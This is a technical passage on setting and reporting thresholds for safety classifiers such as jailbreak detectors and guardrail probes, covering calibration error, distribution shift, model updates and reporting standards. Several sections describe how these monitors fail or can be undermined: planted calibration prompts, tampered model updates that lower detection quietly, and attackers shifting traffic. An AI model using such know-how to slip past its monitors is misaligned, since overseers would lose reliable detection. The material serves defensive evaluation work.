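The multiplier is n + 1 because a new clean score is equally likely to land in any of the n + 1 gaps around n sorted scores. Suppose the ten digits are the calibration set (the inputs used to set t) and r is 20%. The position is 0.2 × 11 = 2.2, which rounds down to 2, so t is the second-lowest score, 0.62. Two of the eleven gaps are below that score, so the classifier should refuse about 18% of new digits. A threshold of 0.70 refuses exactly two of the ten calibration digits, but it would refuse 27% of new ones on average. For a safeguard classifier, which blocks inputs with high scores, the operator counts from the top of the list.

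If no threshold meets the limit, the evaluator should say so. *CrisisFake* (2026), which tests detectors of AI-written disaster posts, reports the threshold as undefined in that case.

### Why the reported rates need separate data

When a threshold is chosen on the same data used to report the result, the result partly reflects luck in that data. Suppose an operator wants the highest success rate on the ten digits with at most 20% failures. The best threshold is t = 0.88, which gives 50% success and 20% failure. It does well because the attack on item 7 reached only 0.86 and item 5 has a clean confidence of exactly 0.88. New digits won't have scores that happen to suit the threshold this well.

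Levis, Bhandari and colleagues measured this bias in depression screening, where a questionnaire score above a cut-off counts as positive. In *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* (2024), they drew random samples from the pooled data of 44,503 people and picked the cut-off that performed best in each. This overstated sensitivity, the share of depressed people detected, by an average of 6.4 percentage points with 100 people per sample and 1.8 points with 1,000. Fixing the cut-off in advance removed the bias.

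Reading a threshold from test data is still useful for comparing two classifiers at the same refusal rate. *NormDetect* (2026) does this with two detectors of machine-written text and notes that the resulting threshold isn't an operating point for either.

Setting t on the training data can be even worse. Tapal and Bagley (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Neural Biomarker Identification Systems*, tested systems that identify people from electrical brain signals. One type of classifier had its threshold set on its training recordings, with a target of refusing 10% of recordings from genuine users. On two datasets with few recordings per person, it refused 78.5% and 52.4% of their new recordings. Attacks almost never succeeded on those datasets, but that is little evidence of robustness when the classifier also refused so many genuine users' recordings.

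### How far the refusal rate can miss its target

If the true clean refusal rate is 1%, a test on 1,000 clean inputs gives 10 refusals on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1000\times0.01\times0.99}\approx3.1$. With 10,000 inputs, the average is 100 and the standard deviation is 9.9. The relative error therefore falls from about 31% to 10%.

The threshold also depends on which clean inputs the operator collected. According to *FARE* (2026), if t is at position j among n independent scores without ties, the true refusal rate follows a Beta(j, n + 1 − j) distribution. At a 1% target, 1,000 calibration inputs give a true rate between about 0.5% and 1.7% in 95% of cases. A test on another 1,000 inputs adds its own error, so the number of refusals in that test has a standard deviation of about 4.4 instead of 3.1.

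*Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision--Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026) repeatedly split the same watermark detector data into 200 items for setting the threshold and 800 for testing it. The target false alarm rate was 5%, but the measured rate ranged from 2.38% to 8.62% over 20 splits, with a standard deviation of 1.82 points. Sampling error alone would produce a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, so it accounts for most of the variation.

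*Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) approximates the number of clean inputs needed as $n\approx4/(w^2p)$, where p is the target rate and w is the acceptable relative error at 95% confidence. Measuring a 1% rate to within a quarter of its value takes about 6,400 clean inputs, and a 0.1% rate takes about 64,000.

Guaranteeing that the rate won't exceed the target is a stricter requirement than meeting the target on average. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) calculates that 95% confidence in a rate of at most 1% takes at least 299 clean items. With 299, the operator must set t at the lowest confidence score among them, so that none are refused. With 1,000, the operator can refuse at most four.

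### Intervals on both axes

Both rates that define a point on the curve have sampling error. At a threshold fixed in advance, the success and failure rates are each a count divided by N, so a standard binomial interval works for each. For the ten digits at t = 0.9, the exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% interval is 12% to 74% for the success rate of 40%, and 3% to 56% for the failure rate of 20%. Together, the two intervals form a rectangle around the point. The chance that both contain their true values is only guaranteed to be at least 90%, so an evaluator who wants 95% for the rectangle should use two 97.5% intervals.

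These intervals apply to one threshold at a time. For the whole curve, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives a band of $\pm\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2N)}$ around each rate, which holds at every threshold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ. With 1,000 inputs and 95% confidence, the band is ±4.3 percentage points. If the evaluator stores M, the band for the failure rate applies to thresholds above 1/2. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Classification Performance* (2024) constructs bands for the related ROC curve from separate intervals for its two rates.

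To compare two classifiers, the evaluator can resample the test inputs with replacement and recompute both curves each time. Each resampled input should keep its clean and attacked scores from both classifiers, because an input that is hard for one may also be hard for the other. Near-duplicate inputs should be resampled as a group, since a hundred copies of one jailbreak provide much less information than a hundred different jailbreaks.

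None of these intervals covers the error from a weak attack.

### Choosing by expected cost

An operator who can put prices on failures and refusals doesn't have to start from a refusal rate. Let a be the attack share (the share of inputs that come from an attacker), R(t) the clean refusal rate, and $C_F$ and $C_R$ the costs of a failure and a clean refusal. The expected cost per input is

$$C(t)=a\,F(t)\,C_F+(1-a)\,R(t)\,C_R$$

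For the ten digits, t = 0.62 gives a failure rate of 60% and a clean refusal rate of 10%, while t = 0.9 gives 20% and 60%. Suppose a failure has a loss of 20 and a refusal has a loss of 1.

| Attack share | Cost per input, t = 0.62 | Cost per input, t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| 5% | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| 10% | 1.29 | 0.94 |
| 20% | 2.48 | 1.28 |

The two thresholds have the same expected loss at an attack share of 1/17, or about 5.9%. The looser threshold has the lower loss below that share, and the stricter one does above it.

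Attackers control the attack share. If an operator sees 1% attacks this month and chooses t = 0.62, attackers have a reason to send more. Comparing thresholds over a range of plausible shares is safer. If the share could be anything up to 10%, t = 0.9 has a lower worst-case loss than t = 0.62 (0.94 compared with 1.29).

The formula also leaves out clean inputs that the classifier answers wrongly, such as item 9 at t = 0.62. If such a mistake does as much harm as a successful attack, t = 0.9 results in less harm at every attack share. Forced refusals need their own term if they do any harm. Choosing t to minimize harm also requires attacking the calibration inputs, which choosing it by refusal rate doesn't.

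### Attack results over a range of thresholds

Tapal and Bagley report attack results at five thresholds, each named after the share of genuine recordings it was meant to refuse. Their attacker alters a stolen recording in one of eight ways and sees only whether the system accepts it, so Tapal and Bagley had to rerun the attack at each threshold. The table gives the percentage of false identities that their simplest classifier accepted. The no-attack column uses unaltered recordings from other people at the 10% threshold.

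| Recording | No attack, 10% | Attack, 5% | Attack, 10% | Attack, 15% | Attack, 20% | Attack, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching for a target face | 10.3 | 23.7 | 13.5 | 9.8 | 7.0 | 4.1 |
| Resting, eyes open | 81.8 | 89.1 | 78.4 | 70.6 | 65.3 | 57.3 |

A stricter threshold helps a lot in the face task but leaves the resting system useless. The no-attack column is needed to interpret the 78.4%, because the attack did slightly worse than sending the recording unaltered. None of the attack's eight methods includes that option, so these figures aren't worst-case failure rates.

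The refusal rates in the column labels are also only targets. In the face task, the 10% threshold refused 23.7% of new genuine recordings on average, so a published curve should plot the measured refusal rate.

### When harmless traffic differs from the calibration data

The sampling errors above assume that the calibration inputs resemble the inputs in use. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption for jailbreak detectors. The study ran five detectors on four chat models. Four of the detectors use a language model's internal signals, and the fifth uses how unusual the text is. The study set each threshold to block 5% of 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. It then measured the share blocked among 500 prompts each from WildChat and ToxicChat, two collections of real chatbot use.

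The MTK detector blocked between 11.6% and 27.2% of the harmless ToxicChat prompts, depending on the chat model. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model blocked more than 5% of harmless prompts. With only 200 calibration prompts, chance could plausibly produce rates up to about 9%, but most combinations were above that. The small calibration set wasn't the main cause, because MTK blocked fewer harmless prompts when Tehabsim and colleagues set its threshold on equally few ToxicChat prompts than it did with the Dolly threshold.

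Recalibrating on ToxicChat lowered the share of harmless prompts that MTK blocked to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but MTK also caught fewer attacks. On Llama-2, its average detection rate over twelve kinds of published jailbreak fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. The threshold that gave the 96.5% rate had also blocked 23.6% of harmless prompts.

A small error in the threshold can greatly change the detection rate. For one kind of jailbreak on Llama-2, MTK's detection rate rose from 11.4% to 100% as the share of harmless prompts blocked rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. An operator whose threshold is near such a jump needs a large calibration set.

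Inputs can also change over time while the classifier stays the same. *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS* (2026) identifies ships by small peculiarities in their radio signals. A threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate gave a rate of 20.9% when used at least ten days later. Resetting it on newer signals lowered the rate to 5.3%.

### When the underlying model changes

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied probes, which are safeguards that read a language model's internal signals. They trained a probe on one version of a model and set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then replaced the model with a later version without changing the probe or threshold. They ran 18 of these tests on 16 updates of openly available models, with two of the updates tested on two datasets each.

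The share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in eight of the first nine tests, which were mostly updates from a raw model to one trained to follow instructions. It at least doubled in only two of the other nine, which were mostly updates between instruction-following versions, and fell by more than half in one. The two groups also differed in how the model received its prompts, so the type of update may not explain the difference.

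The largest increase in the rate was from 1.01% to 15.12%. In the test where the rate fell, detection of harmful prompts dropped from 73.8% to 36.5%. But the area under the ROC curve changed by at most 0.0058 in all 18 tests, so an operator who monitored only the area would have missed these changes.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. If harmless scores follow a normal distribution, a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the mean flags 1% of them. Raising every score by one standard deviation increases the share flagged to about 9%. The area stays the same because harmful scores rise by the same amount. In the real updates, the spread of scores also changed, and Shire and Kim could explain most of the changes using the new mean and spread.

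They tested several repairs. The table gives the share of harmless prompts flagged after each repair, divided by the 1% target, for the first nine tests.

| Repair | Result (1 is on target) | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reset the threshold on 1,000 stored harmless prompts | 0.98 to 1.02 | Ten harmful prompts planted among them cut detection to between 0.6% and 1.7% |
| Keep the threshold at the same rank among 1,000 live prompts, 1% of them harmful | 0.98 to 1.09 | Falls to between 0.12 and 0.31 if the harmful share rises to 5% after the update |
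| Rescale the probe's inputs using equal numbers of harmless and harmful prompts | 1.01 to 1.71 | With live traffic instead, overshoots to between 4.74 and 24.36 |
| Convert the new model's signals to resemble the old one's (ridge regression) | Off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all nine | The operator still has to measure the rate |

Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts is clearly the best of these repairs, provided attackers can't add to the store. The planted prompts do so much damage because a threshold set to flag 1% of 1,000 prompts depends on the ten highest scores, and ten high-scoring harmful prompts can account for all of them. Repairs that use live traffic have the same problem as the cost formula, since attackers can change the proportion of prompts that are harmful.

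Berlin's method applies the same reset to every threshold at once. After each model update, it converts raw scores so that each threshold on the converted scores keeps the same target false positive rate, such as flagging 0.1% of harmless inputs at 0.5. Other software can then keep its thresholds when the model changes.

### A moved cut-off or a worse ranking

Resetting the threshold restores the clean refusal rate, but the failure rate at the new threshold may differ from its earlier value. Suppose an update lowers every clean and attacked score of the ten digits by 0.10. At t = 0.75, the clean refusal rate rises from 40% to 50% and the failure rate falls from 40% to 30%. Lowering t to 0.65 restores both to 40%, because the update shifted every score equally and left their ranking unchanged.

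Now suppose the update leaves the clean scores alone but lets the attacker reach 0.90 on items 5 and 10. At t = 0.75, the failure rate rises to 60%, but the clean refusal rate is still 40%, so a check on clean inputs wouldn't detect the change. The update has worsened the ranking, which recalibration can't repair, so the operator has to refuse half the clean inputs to get failures back to 40%.

Comparing failure rates at the same clean refusal rate distinguishes a moved cut-off from a worse ranking, as it did for the document filters in the previous section. In Shire and Kim's test with the largest increase, resetting the threshold brought detection to 35.1%, compared with 39.6% before the update. The moved cut-off caused most of the problem, but the ranking at strict thresholds had also worsened a little.

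If only the harmless traffic has changed, the stored attack scores are still valid for the inputs the evaluator attacked, so the operator can recalibrate t and read the new failure rate from the existing record. If the classifier or the model beneath it has changed, the old attacks may no longer be the best ones. Rescoring them gives only a lower bound on the new failure rate, so the evaluator needs a new attack run and a new curve.

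Testing on clean inputs also can't reveal deliberate tampering with an update. Shire and Kim showed that an attacker who controls the update could reduce detection for one category of harmful prompt while the overall area and the estimated rate of harmless prompts flagged looked normal. The attack worked for one of three targeted categories, in three of five training runs. Testing on a secret set of labelled harmful prompts from each category caught all three cases, but they designed this check after seeing the attack and didn't test it against an attacker trying to evade it.

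### What a published curve must state

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Data split | Which inputs trained the classifier, set t and produced the reported rates, with the number of each and where the clean inputs came from |
| Threat model | What the attacker knows, which changes to the input are allowed, the perturbation budget, and whether the attacker may retry after a refusal |
| Attack and stopping rule | The objective, steps and starting points, whether the attack continues after the first error, and whether the unaltered input is a candidate |
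| Denominator | Whether each rate divides by all inputs or only accepted ones, and how it treats clean errors and forced refusals |
| Intervals | The method and confidence level for both rates, and whether they apply to single thresholds or the whole curve |
| Reruns | The thresholds at which the evaluator repeated the attack, and the gap from the swept failure rate at each |
| Date | When the evaluator collected the clean data and ran the attack, the exact versions of the classifier and any model beneath it, and the date of the last recalibration |
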